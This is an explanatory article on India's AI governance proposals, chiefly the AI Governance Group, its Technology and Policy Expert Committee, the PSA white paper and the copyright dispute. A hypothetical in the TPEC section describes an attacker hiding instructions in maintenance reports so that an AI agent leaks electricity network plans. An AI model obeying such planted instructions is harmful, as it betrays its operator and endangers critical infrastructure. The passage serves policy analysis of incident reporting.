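# India's proposed AI Governance Group and its expert committee

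## How India governs AI and where the white paper came from

Advisers to the Indian government proposed the AI Governance Group (AIGG) in November 2025, and again in January 2026, to coordinate the ministries and regulators that deal with artificial intelligence. A panel of specialists, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), would advise it. The January proposal appeared in *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, a white paper from the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), the government's chief adviser on science and technology. In April 2026 the government set up a coordinating body with a different design, chaired by the IT minister.

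The case for any such body starts from the state of Indian law, in which no single statute and no single regulator covers AI.

### The laws India relies on

India has no general AI law. On 19 December 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and information technology, told the upper house of parliament that the country did not need one at this stage. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), the official release of his answer, the government relies on the Information Technology Act, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and sector-specific rules. Sectoral regulators, which have legal powers over one field, still enforce the law within their mandates. The policy adds no independent audits, appeals or oversight body with statutory powers.

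Prasada was describing the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had published on 5 November 2025. The committee that drafted the Guidelines wanted India to govern the uses of AI, through the regulator for each field, and to leave the underlying technology alone. Its argument for doing without a new law was that existing statutes already reach many of the harms. An annex gives examples, which the committee offered as illustrations and not as a full list:

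| Harm | Laws that the committee listed |
|---|---|
| Impersonating someone with a deepfake | Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita 2023 (the criminal code); Information Technology Act 2000 |
| Training a model on personal data without consent | Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023; Information Technology Act 2000 |
| Misleading advertisements about an AI service | Consumer Protection Act 2019 |
| Using AI trading to distort the securities market | SEBI Act 1992; Banking Regulation Act 1949; guidelines from the securities regulator and the central bank |
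| Discrimination by an AI recruitment tool | Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act 2016; Transgender Persons Act 2019; Code on Wages 2019; the 1989 act against atrocities on Scheduled Castes and Tribes |

The last row shows how patchy legal coverage can be. Dealing with a biased hiring tool takes four statutes, most of which protect particular groups and none of which is specifically about automated hiring.

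Many bodies apply these laws. MeitY is the lead (or "nodal") ministry for AI, while other ministries and the sectoral regulators issue and enforce rules in their own fields. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model is subject to several bodies. The Reserve Bank of India supervises it as a lender, and its 2022 guidelines on digital lending require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions. The Data Protection Board can investigate misuse of the applicants' profiles. CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, requires the bank to report any break-in to the system within six hours and to keep its logs for 180 days. The drafting committee cited India's lack of a lead regulator for emerging technologies as one reason for wanting a coordinated effort across government.

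The committee also conceded that the existing laws have gaps. The Information Technology Act is more than two decades old. Its definition of "intermediary" covers telecom companies, search engines and even cyber cafes, but the committee could not say clearly how it applies to systems that generate content. Intermediaries are immune from liability for unlawful material that other people post, provided they do not modify it, and the committee thought that many generative systems would fall outside that protection. The committee also asked for a review of whether AI models that read radiology images could be used to get round India's ban on tests to determine the sex of a foetus, which exists because such tests enable sex-selective abortion.

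Since then the government has moved away from Prasada's position. In February 2026 it amended the rules under the Information Technology Act to define synthetic content and to make platforms take down such content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it. Large social media companies must also ask users to declare synthetic content, and must check those declarations by technical means and label the content before publication, as the law firm CMS explains in *AI laws and regulation in India*. In July the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the time had probably come for separate legislation, The Pioneer reported in *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised to release a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework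 in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) that the ministry attributed the paper's delay to recent advances in AI models. For now, India still relies on older statutes to govern AI, including the data protection act, which parliament passed in August 2023. Three years later, the act's provisions on children's data were still awaiting full implementation, as Nadkarni noted in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026).

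### What the Principal Scientific Adviser can and cannot do

The government created the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) in November 1999 to advise the prime minister and the cabinet on science and technology. Since August 2018 it has been under the Cabinet Secretariat, the department that serves the whole cabinet. The current adviser is Ajay Kumar Sood, a physicist. The office's *About Office of PSA* gives these details.

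Besides giving advice, the PSA chairs the Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council, according to India Science and Technology's *Office of Principal Scientific Adviser*. The office also designs and coordinates large science missions involving several ministries, according to Vikaspedia's *Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser*. These roles give the PSA good grounds to convene departments on a technical subject, and the standing to commission a study or publish a paper.

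It does not give the PSA power over any of them. The office runs no regulatory regime, and it cannot issue rules that bind a company or direct a ministry to act. When the committee behind the Guidelines sorted India's public bodies by function, it put the PSA's office among the advisory bodies, which supply briefings and strategic advice. It left rule-making, enforcement and complaints to the ministries and regulators. Another body, usually MeitY, therefore has to carry out anything the PSA's office recommends on AI.

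### The techno-legal approach

Under a techno-legal approach, engineers build legal requirements into a system's design so that software can apply them automatically or produce evidence that people have followed them. The Guidelines summarize this as "digital architecture enforces what law requires". For example, an ordinary data protection rule requires a company to obtain consent, but a regulator may only find out much later that the company failed to do so. A techno-legal system does not transfer the data until it has a valid consent on file.

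India's usual example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a set of technical standards for sharing personal data. iSPIRT, a technology think tank, conceived it in 2016, and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a draft discussion paper on it in August 2020, according to iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*. DEPA was first used in finance.

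Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants six months of bank statements. Under DEPA, the shopkeeper approves a consent token, a machine-readable permission for particular data to go to a particular recipient, and the bank releases the statements on that basis. The shopkeeper can revoke the permission later, whereas someone who signs a paper form and hands over copies has little say in what happens next. Every transfer also leaves a trail that an auditor can verify, which iSPIRT's *Privacy in the Age of AI* presents as a help to regulators.

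Extending this to AI is harder. The drafting committee discussed "DEPA for AI Training", which applies the same architecture to training data, and saw that it would make the use of personal data more transparent and easier to audit. But the committee also cautioned that privacy-preserving techniques can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and that the architecture has little to contribute once training is over. For example, a consent trail can help a hospital prove that patient records entered a training set lawfully, but it doesn't show whether the finished model gives worse diagnoses to women. To address such problems, the committee wanted bias audits, transparency requirements and sector-specific regulation alongside the technical tools. iSPIRT itself acknowledges an ongoing debate over whether individual consent can adequately protect people when developers train AI on their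 data.

The committee generally advised using techno-legal measures where they serve a clear, existing regulatory aim and would benefit many people. It thought they work best when tested beforehand.

### From the advisory group to the white paper

An annex to the Guidelines describes the about three years of work that led to the white paper. In 2023 the government set up a high-level advisory group on AI, chaired by the PSA. The group formed a subcommittee on governance, whose members included Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of iSPIRT. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report for comment in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals.

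In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee to review the comments and produce a final text. Ravindran chaired the committee, which also included Ghosh, Sharma, officials from MeitY and the telecoms department, a partner at the law firm Trilegal and a few outside specialists. It produced the Guidelines of November 2025, which have a preface by Sood and a foreword by Krishnan. The white paper followed on 23 January 2026, according to the PSA's listing.

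The two documents therefore share an origin. The PSA's advisory group began the work, MeitY took it over and finished it, and the PSA's office then wrote its own white paper on the subject. Some of the same people took part throughout the drafting, and Sharma's involvement may help explain why DEPA is so prominent in the Guidelines.

### What the white paper contains

The white paper begins by criticising existing law. According to a summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026), a register for people who sit on Indian company boards, the current mix of statutes, sector rules and voluntary standards offers some protection but is largely reactive and was not designed for the whole life of an AI system. *Flagging governance risks*, from the news outlet DT Next, explains that provisions on impersonation, obscenity or defamation usually apply after the harm has happened. By then it may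 be extremely difficult to correct a model trained on biased or unlawfully collected data, and the flaw remains when the model is used in health care, lending or welfare. The PSA's office was also concerned that small firms and public agencies often lack the people and tools to audit a system or monitor how it behaves in use.

This is a gloomier reading of the law than the one Prasada had given parliament five weeks earlier. The remedy on offer is a "law-plus" model, in the Independent Directors Databank's phrase, which keeps the existing statutes and adds technical controls at five stages:

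- data collection
- protection of data while in use
- training and assessment of the model
- safe inference, which is the stage at which a trained model produces its outputs
- "agentic" systems, which take actions on their own

The controls include audit logs, bias tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring while the system runs. Larger or riskier deployments would face stricter requirements. India's digital public infrastructure, such as the Aadhaar identity system and the UPI payment network, would help spread the controls cheaply. For deepfakes, the PSA's office suggested going beyond takedowns and using cryptographic records of where content came from.

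The law firm AMLEGALS, in *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"*, highlights the white paper's distinction between AI users and AI subjects. If a welfare officer consults an eligibility model about a family's benefits, the officer is the user and the family is the subject. The family may never learn that a model was involved. The white paper calls for specific protections for AI subjects.

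The institutional proposals are the AIGG, the TPEC, an AI Safety Institute (AISI) for research and testing, a national database of AI incidents, and voluntary industry commitments with incentives. Much depends on them because, according to an admission reported by DT Next, many techno-legal tools are still immature, have no common standard and lack formal legal recognition. For example, a lender may keep perfect automated logs and still not know whether the Reserve Bank will accept them as proof of compliance. Somebody has to decide which tools count, in which fields and to what standard, and the PSA's office has no power to do so alone.

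On its page *Artificial Intelligence*, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes the white papers as "explanatory briefs" meant to stimulate discussion and says their views "should not be construed as formal policy positions of the Office". The disclaimer covers the whole series, which also includes a December 2025 paper on access to AI infrastructure and a March 2026 paper on Indian foundation models. Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Regulation in India* lists the papers as non-binding.

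A ministry could therefore ignore the white paper without breaking any rule or going against a government decision. The plan for an AIGG has more official backing in the Guidelines, because the lead ministry commissioned and published them, but it is still a committee's recommendation with no legal force of its own.

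## The proposed AI Governance Group

The PSA's office wanted the AIGG to address "the current fragmentation in governance and operational processes" (quoted in Lokmat Times, *India unveils "techno-legal" AI governance framework to balance innovation and risk*, 2026). Fragmentation means that several public bodies handle the same AI question and none is responsible for coordinating their answers. A company may then receive a rule that no other regulator expected, or conflicting signals from two departments about what the law should be. Both have happened in India since 2024.

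### The March 2024 advisory on untested models

On 1 March 2024, days after a minister complained about an answer Google's Gemini gave about the prime minister, MeitY sent an advisory to online platforms. It told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. It also told them to label the output as possibly unreliable and to report back to the ministry within 15 days.

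MeitY did not explain how to apply for permission, who would decide or what test a model had to pass. The legal basis was also doubtful, because the ministry relied on due diligence rules for online intermediaries, which contain no licensing scheme for AI.

Start-up founders and investors objected immediately. On 4 March Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, wrote on X that the permission requirement was for large platforms and would not apply to start-ups. The advisory itself did not include this exception. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that kept the labelling but dropped the permission requirement and the status report.

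The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote both versions of the advisory, but the advisory affected fields that other bodies regulate. For example, the securities regulator, SEBI, already oversaw stockbrokers. For two weeks in March 2024, a broker that wanted to add a chatbot to its trading app could reasonably have wondered whether it also needed MeitY's permission, and SEBI could not have answered that question.

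The February 2026 amendment on synthetic content kept the labelling idea and gave it legal force, which the advisory lacked. It does not require anyone to seek permission before releasing a model. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* had also advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing conditions unless they considered them necessary.

### The dispute over copyright in AI training

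The commerce ministry's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) is responsible for copyright. In April 2025 it set up a committee to examine whether developers may lawfully train AI models on copyrighted works, and whether anyone can own copyright in a model's output. A few months later MeitY's drafting committee also took up the training question, and it published before DPIIT's committee did.

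The drafting committee thought existing law might not permit much AI training. Section 52 of the Copyright Act allows "fair dealing" with a work for private or personal use, including research. The committee took this to exclude commercial use and research by institutions. In the Guidelines, it suggested that DPIIT consider an approach that allows text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material) while protecting copyright holders. Elsewhere it mentioned amending copyright law to enable large-scale training. It left the matter to DPIIT's committee and said it was awaiting that committee's detailed recommendations.

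In December 2025 that committee published a working paper proposing a different solution, a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, but would have to pay royalties set under the law. They would not need the owner's permission, and the owner could not refuse. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, sat on the committee and dissented.

Under either position, a developer could use a newspaper's archive without negotiating with the newspaper. The main difference is whether the developer would have to pay. A developer relying on a text and data mining exception would normally owe the newspaper nothing, whereas under the compulsory licence even a small Indian start-up would owe a royalty.

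On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI, which ANI accuses of training the models behind ChatGPT on its articles without permission. Thyagarajan reported in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge found, on a first view of ANI's case, that the training was fair dealing under Section 52(1)(a) and did not infringe copyright. This reading of the section is more generous than that of DPIIT's drafting committee, which had not reached a firm conclusion on the point.

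Bansal was concerned that developing a large language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from multiple sources. He also thought an injunction would harm models under development in India and the millions of people there who use ChatGPT, many of them without paying. The first concern is not a strong objection to DPIIT's proposal, because a blanket licence would spare developers from dealing with many separate owners. The ruling also leaves open the possibility that AI training sometimes requires a licence, as Thyagarajan pointed out.

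DPIIT's committee had promised a second working paper by February 2026. On 4 October it still had not prepared the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). For now, one court has issued an interim ruling that favours developers in India, one department has a pending proposal to charge them royalties, and advice from another ministry's committee points towards an exception.

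### Who would sit on the group

The drafting committee wanted a "small, permanent and effective inter-agency body" and suggested these members:

| Role | Suggested members |
|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) |
| Government agencies | MeitY; Ministry of Home Affairs; Ministry of External Affairs; Department of Science and Technology; Department of Telecommunications |
| Regulators | Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI); Competition Commission of India; Data Protection Board; sectoral bodies such as the Reserve Bank of India, SEBI, the Indian Council of Medical Research and the University Grants Commission |
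| Advisory bodies | NITI Aayog; Office of the PSA |

The committee called this list illustrative and open to periodic review. It names 14 institutions, and its row for regulators ends with "etc." If each institution sent one official, the group would already be large for a body meant to be small and to make decisions.

The list of suggested members also does not name the ministries for agriculture, education and health, the insurance regulator, CERT-In or DPIIT, even though a separate table in the Guidelines lists them as responsible for AI in their own fields. The finance ministry is missing as well, even though the committee made it responsible, together with the Reserve Bank, for AI governance in the financial sector.

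There is a reasonable argument for having the PSA chair the group. The PSA's office runs no industry programme like MeitY's IndiaAI Mission, so a regulator that disagreed with MeitY might expect a fairer hearing. The drawback is that the other members could listen to the PSA without changing what they do. The PSA is only an ordinary member of the body that the government set up in April 2026.

### What the group would do

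The committee suggested five main functions for the AIGG:

- coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sectoral regulators, and oversee issues that cut across sectors
- review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines so that firms are held accountable for complying with Indian law
- oversee national initiatives on AI governance in the public and private sectors
- promote responsible innovation and the beneficial use of AI in key sectors
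- study emerging risks, gaps in regulation and the need to amend laws

The AIGG was also to look at how the Information Technology Act classifies AI systems and at unresolved questions about training AI on personal data. With help from its expert committee, the TPEC, it was to examine content authentication, or ways to tell whether AI made or altered a picture, recording or text.

The Guidelines were loosely drafted on content authentication. In one passage the committee wanted the AIGG to make recommendations to agencies such as MeitY, and in another it wanted the AIGG to issue guidelines itself. The difference matters to platforms because a recommendation to MeitY would not bind them to anything until the ministry acted on it, while a guideline might directly specify which watermark to use. MeitY wrote its rules on synthetic content before any coordinating body existed.

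The group's rank is similarly ambiguous. The committee called it a "decision-making body" and, in the action plan, a "high-level policy making body", but left MeitY responsible for the overall adoption and regulation of AI systems. The committee did not specify whose view would prevail if, for example, the AIGG concluded that AI companions for teenagers needed age checks and MeitY disagreed.

### What the white paper changed

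In the January 2026 white paper, the PSA's office kept the group's name, its chair and its task of coordinating ministries, regulators and advisory bodies. The most important addition was the aim of uniform standards, which summaries by Lokmat Times and AMLEGALS both mention.

Uniform standards matter more under a techno-legal approach than under ordinary regulation, because software needs exact instructions. For example, if the Reserve Bank, SEBI and the insurance regulator each want an audit log of automated decisions in a different format, a company that sells loans, mutual funds and insurance through one app has to build three logging systems instead of one. Lokmat Times reported that the PSA's office wanted to prevent "siloed" approaches and give businesses clarity.

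This aim does not fit easily with the committee's earlier advice. The Guidelines left each regulator to choose between an industry code, a technical standard, an advisory and a binding rule for each problem, and to pick the least burdensome option that would work. The more the AIGG standardises, the less room a regulator has to choose. For instance, a log that suits a bank may be too costly for a small clinic, or may record too much about its patients.

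The PSA's office also strengthened the wording on legislation. In the drafting committee's list, the group would study the need for amendments, whereas in the white paper it would recommend them. The change is modest, since a group that studied the need for amendments would presumably report its findings. In mid-February 2026, an explainer from PIB, the government's press bureau, still listed the AIGG among the institutions India was going to establish.

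### The coordination committee suggested in January 2025

The AIGG grew out of a proposal in the January 2025 draft report of the PSA's subcommittee on governance. The subcommittee asked MeitY and the PSA to set up a standing inter-ministerial coordination committee or governance group that would bring the main public institutions together around a common plan.

Unlike the AIGG, the body the subcommittee proposed would have included non-official members from industry and universities alongside officials from ministries and regulators. A technical secretariat inside MeitY would have supported it, with duties that included studying the AI industry and running a database of incidents.

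By November 2025 the drafting committee had removed outside members from the AIGG, reserving it for public bodies, and moved the specialists into the TPEC, which only advises. This makes it easier for regulators to speak freely. The Competition Commission, for example, could hardly discuss its worries about an AI company with that company's representative in the room. But people outside government lost a direct say. In a discussion of copyright, authors and developers would have no seat, and officials would tell the group about their interests.

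### What "coordinate" would allow

The AIGG could help, for example, if a bank's credit-scoring model used location data bought from an app company and rejected an unusually high number of applicants from certain districts. The Reserve Bank would be concerned with the lending, the Data Protection Board with the location data, and MeitY with the technology in general.

The Principal Scientific Adviser could convene the three regulators. They might discover that each had received complaints about the same supplier, or agree that the Reserve Bank should act first. Convening regulators is probably the group's most useful power, and it needs no legal basis. But the drafting committee did not propose any duty to attend, share documents or answer by a deadline, so a regulator with a confidential investigation under way could decline to discuss it.

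The AIGG could then issue guidelines, perhaps asking lenders to test such models for bias by district. Under Indian law, guidelines without a basis in statute cannot impose new duties on private companies, so a bank could ignore them without breaking the law. If the Reserve Bank put the same test into a direction under the Banking Regulation Act, the bank would have to comply, and the Reserve Bank could penalise it if it did not.

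The group might also find that no law clearly covers the sale of the location data, and could recommend an amendment. The ministry in charge of the relevant act would then have to draft a bill. The cabinet would have to approve the bill before parliament considered it.

None of these steps could bind a regulator created by statute. The Reserve Bank, SEBI, TRAI, the Competition Commission, the University Grants Commission and the Data Protection Board all get their powers from acts of parliament, which a group set up by executive order cannot override. The health ministry has more direct influence over the Indian Council of Medical Research, because the council is a research body under the ministry and has no founding statute.

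The government can bind several of these regulators. Section 16 of the SEBI Act, Section 25 of the TRAI Act and Section 55 of the Competition Act require the regulator to follow the central government's written directions on policy. The Competition Act excludes technical and administrative matters. Section 7 of the Reserve Bank of India Act allows the government to give the bank directions in the public interest after consulting its governor, though governments have been very reluctant to use this power.

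An AIGG recommendation could therefore become binding if the ministry able to direct the relevant regulator issued it as a direction. The Department of Telecommunications, which can direct TRAI, is on the list of suggested members. The list includes SEBI and the Reserve Bank, but not the finance ministry, which is best able to direct them. It also omits the corporate affairs ministry, which can direct the Competition Commission.

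### How the copyright dispute would reach the group

DPIIT would not initially have been a member of the AIGG, and nothing in the proposal would have required it to submit its compulsory licence for discussion. The issue could still have reached the group in several ways. MeitY could have raised it, since its own drafting committee had taken a position. The TPEC could have reported it as a gap in the law. The PSA could have invited DPIIT to a meeting or, because the list of members was only illustrative, suggested adding it to the group.

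At a meeting, DPIIT could have explained how it would calculate royalties, and MeitY could have estimated what they would cost the start-ups that the IndiaAI Mission supports. The Competition Commission might have had views on having a single body collect the royalties. The departments might have found a compromise, such as a licence that is free for small developers until they have substantial revenue.

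Without a compromise, the AIGG could not have chosen between them. DPIIT administers the Copyright Act, and a compulsory licence for AI training would require amending it. Under the government's Transaction of Business Rules, when a matter concerns more than one department, all of them must agree before an order is issued, or the decision goes to the cabinet. Parliament would then have to pass the amendment. In the meantime, judges interpret the existing act, as Bansal did in July 2026, and they need not follow a coordinating body's opinion.

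The best time to intervene would have been the second half of 2025, when the two committees were working in parallel. A standing group could have asked them to share evidence, or at least to publish their conclusions together. It is unclear how much this would have achieved, since the drafting committee already knew about DPIIT's work and openly deferred to it. The main problem was that people who own creative work and companies that want to train AI on it have conflicting interests, and somebody with political authority has to settle that conflict.

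The government did not close this gap when it created the new group. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), the office memorandum that established it, lists ten members, and DPIIT is not among them.

### Does the group need a statute?

The main argument for a group without a statute is speed. A ministry can create one with an office memorandum, a written executive order. In April 2026, MeitY did so with a two-page memorandum and its minister's approval. A new act would have to go through drafting, consultation, cabinet and parliament, and might then have to wait for rules before taking effect. The data protection act, for example, had a slow start. Still, even the memorandum came more than five months after the Guidelines, so the advantage in speed should not be exaggerated.

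A group of this kind is also easy to change. The government can add DPIIT by issuing another memorandum if copyright becomes urgent, or abolish the group if it proves useless. This flexibility is valuable when nobody is sure which AI problems will matter in two years. A statutory authority would also need staff, and it might well hire away the few AI specialists at India's existing regulators, whose limited capacity already worried the drafting committee.

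An obvious objection is that a coordinating body without powers cannot settle a dispute between bodies that refuse to give way. Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* criticises the wider policy, describing the AIGG and self-regulation as parts of a hands-off approach that specifically addresses only deepfakes. On this view, the group may give the impression of oversight while companies carry on much as they like.

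India's financial regulators have shown how badly informal coordination can fail. In April 2010 SEBI barred 14 life insurers from selling unit-linked policies, which combine insurance with an investment fund, unless they registered with it. The insurance regulator told the insurers to keep selling them. Both regulators had statutory backing and neither would yield. In June the government issued an ordinance, a temporary law made while parliament is not sitting, which put the products under the insurance regulator's authority.

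Parliament later added a permanent mechanism to the Reserve Bank of India Act. Under Section 45Y, financial regulators that disagree about who has jurisdiction over certain mixed products must refer the matter to a joint committee chaired by the finance minister. The committee's decision binds them. AI could easily cause a similar dispute, for example over a chatbot that gives investment advice, sells insurance and arranges credit in the same conversation. The AIGG could discuss the chatbot but could not decide which regulator was responsible.

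Defenders of the informal model can fairly reply that a statute would make little difference to disputes between ministries, because no committee is going to overrule the cabinet. Most coordination is also more routine than the 2010 case and consists of sharing information, avoiding duplicate rules and agreeing on definitions. India's Financial Stability and Development Council, which the government set up in December 2010, already does this for finance without a statute. It brings together the heads of the main financial regulators.

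That example supports the informal model, but it is less encouraging for the AIGG as designed. The finance minister chairs the council, and its regulators know that the finance ministry can issue policy directions to SEBI and, with more difficulty, to the Reserve Bank. The PSA would have had only persuasion and access to the cabinet through the Cabinet Secretariat. Making a senior minister the chair would probably increase the group's influence more than passing an act that merely confirmed its right to meet and advise.

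A statute would be most useful for a few narrow purposes. It could require regulators to consult each other before issuing overlapping AI rules, and set a deadline for referring a disagreement to someone who can decide it. It could also require the AIGG to publish its recommendations and regulators to explain publicly why they rejected any of them. None of the published proposals for the AIGG included these duties. Imposing these duties would not require a large new authority, and the Section 45Y committee is a precedent for adding such a mechanism to an existing act.

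## The Technology and Policy Expert Committee

The drafting committee wanted MeitY to set up the TPEC, whose specialists would advise the AIGG without belonging to it. It wanted this because few of the officials on the AIGG could have judged for themselves how well a watermark survives editing, or whether a new model can find security flaws in banking software.

### One committee for several fields

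The proposal has a single expert committee, with no separate panels for law or cybersecurity. This suits many AI questions. For example, if the AIGG were considering compulsory watermarks for cloned voices, an engineer could explain whether a watermark would survive a phone call, and a lawyer could explain whether existing law allows the government to require one. With separate panels, officials would have to reconcile the two answers themselves. But a small committee has room for only one or two people from each field, so the AIGG might mistake one lawyer's opinion for the general view of lawyers.

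The *India AI Governance Guidelines* suggest experts with experience in fields such as:

- frontier technology research
- engineering and data science, including machine learning
- law and policy on new technologies
- public administration, whether as a serving or a retired official
- national security and policing

The white paper from the PSA's office lists expertise in law, public policy, machine learning, AI safety and cybersecurity, according to Public TV (2026). It adds AI safety and cybersecurity to the earlier list and drops public administration and national security. Both lists are only examples, so MeitY could have appointed a retired police chief under either, but the skills differ. A cybersecurity engineer knows how to keep intruders out of a hospital's network, whereas a police officer is more likely to know what evidence would convict a fraudster who cloned somebody's voice.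 A former district official might be the only member who can tell whether a local welfare office could carry out a new rule.

### What the committee would brief the group on

The drafting committee named four subjects for the TPEC's briefings:

- newly emerging AI capabilities
- possible risks, and gaps in regulation
- AI policy in the rest of the world
- India's diplomacy on AI

The committee would brief officials on what the latest models can do, ideally before the models are in wide use. It might also brief them on global policy, such as how another country's labelling law is working. It could help prepare India's positions for the G20 or the Global Partnership on AI, two of the forums mentioned in Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026). Its advice on regulatory gaps is the part of its work most likely to change what Indian companies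 have to do.

### From a cybersecurity gap to a decision

Suppose an electricity distributor uses an AI agent to read maintenance reports and schedule repairs. The agent's supplier discovers that an attacker could hide instructions in a report and make the agent send out plans of the electricity network. CERT-In's six-hour reporting rule covers cyber incidents, but the supplier could reasonably conclude that a weakness nobody has exploited yet is not an incident, so other distributors with the same agent might never hear about it.

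The TPEC could learn of the problem from the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was to supply it with risk assessments. The drafting committee also suggested that law enforcement agencies work with the AISI and the TPEC on using incident reports to develop risk frameworks for telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

The TPEC's members would then have to decide whether this was a gap in the rules or a fault in one product. A machine-learning specialist could say whether other agents have the same weakness, which is likely, since hidden instructions work against many of them. A lawyer would check whether CERT-In's reporting rule could already cover it. A security specialist might warn that a public register of unfixed flaws would help attackers, and a former official might ask whether CERT-In has enough staff to read the extra reports.

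Next, the TPEC would brief the AIGG, perhaps setting out a choice between a voluntary reporting code and a legal duty to report to CERT-In in confidence. The AIGG could endorse the duty but not impose it. It would also need to consult the power ministry, which was not on its list of suggested members.

CERT-In would make the final decision. Section 70B of the Information Technology Act allows it to issue binding directions to companies, and it used this power to create the six-hour rule in 2022. If CERT-In's lawyers thought the section did not cover weaknesses that nobody had exploited, MeitY would have to propose an amendment to parliament.

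CERT-In is part of MeitY, so this advice would start in a MeitY committee and end with a MeitY agency. The AIGG, under the PSA, was the only stage where people from outside the ministry could have challenged it.

### The committee appointed in April 2026

MeitY set up the TPEC on 13 April 2026, the same day as the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), the coordinating body that replaced the proposed AIGG. MeitY's office memorandum, *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), lists a chair and five members. The descriptions in the right-hand column below come partly from Tech Observer.

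| Seat | Holder | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Secretary, MeitY | The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan |
| Member | Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras | Machine-learning researcher who chaired the committee that drafted the Guidelines |
| Member | Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar | Computer scientist who used to run C-DAC, MeitY's computing research organisation |
| Member | Representative of Nasscom | Association of software and IT services companies |
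| Member | Representative of the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) | Industry body for data protection and cybersecurity, founded by Nasscom |
| Member | Representative of MAIT | Association of electronics and IT hardware manufacturers |

Whoever is Secretary chairs the committee. Krishnan was still Secretary on 31 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The three associations choose their own representatives, whom the memorandum does not name.

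The TPEC has six terms of reference. Four are the briefing subjects from the Guidelines. The other two are to provide expertise to the "AI Governance Group" so that it can work effectively, and to brief it on matters of national importance in AI policy. MeitY took these almost word for word from the Guidelines and kept the group's old name, although it created the group as the AIGEG that day.

The copying left the TPEC with no task that mentions employment, although the AIGEG also has economic tasks, such as assessing how AI affects jobs. None of the TPEC's named members is an economist. The committee could still treat jobs as a matter of national importance. The omission is less serious than it would have been in the AIGG because the AIGEG's members include the government's Chief Economic Adviser.

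### Which fields are thin or missing

Comparing the appointments with both lists of fields gives a mixed picture:

| Field | Proposed in | Coverage on the appointed committee |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, engineering and data science | Both | Good: Ravindran and Moona |
| Frontier research | Guidelines | Fair: the two professors, but no seat for a laboratory that builds frontier models |
| AI safety | White paper | Thin: mainly Ravindran, who heads a centre for responsible AI |
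| Cybersecurity | White paper | Fair: DSCI, with some help from Moona |
| Public policy | Both | Fair: the chair and the associations, but no independent policy specialist |
| Law | Both | No named lawyer |
| Public administration | Guidelines | The chair |
| National security and law enforcement | Guidelines | No seat |

Law is the most surprising omission. Identifying a regulatory gap requires knowing what existing statutes cover, and the committee that drafted the Guidelines included a technology lawyer for this kind of work. An association might send a lawyer to the TPEC, but that person would represent the association. MeitY can also ask its own legal staff or the law ministry, but the committee would then have only the government's reading of the law and no outside opinion to compare it with.

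The lack of a security or police expert is easier to defend, because the National Security Council Secretariat has a representative on the AIGEG. But the AIGEG would hear the representative's view only after the TPEC had finished its advice. In the electricity example, the TPEC might recommend a public register of weaknesses and only then learn of the security objection.

MAIT's seat matches no field on either list. MAIT's knowledge of hardware could help with questions about chips or devices that run AI, but neither the drafting committee nor the PSA's office had asked for a hardware specialist.

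MeitY announced the committee on 18 April and described its members as experts from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to FinTech BizNews' *TPEC To Support India's AI Governance Architecture* (2026). The first two groups are easy to identify in the memorandum. The digital policy experts must be the chair, the associations' staff or both.

### What the committee has done since

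Tech Observer noted in its report on the appointments that MeitY had not yet announced the TPEC's first meetings or priorities. The ministry does not appear to have announced a meeting or published any of the committee's advice since then. The TPEC may well have met in private, and some useful advice to governments never becomes public.

Aryan reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026) that the AIGEG was preparing in late April to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots. Krishnan raised the prospect of a separate AI law in July. He may have been passing on the TPEC's advice, or giving the ministry's view before the TPEC had considered the question.

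On 31 October Krishnan launched a handbook on DEPA for AI Training, Hindustan Times reported. The drafting committee had wanted somebody to examine the scheme's drawbacks before India adopted it. The TPEC would be a natural place to do that, and Ravindran already knows the arguments. But the TPEC's chair has now publicly backed the scheme, so an unfavourable review would be awkward.

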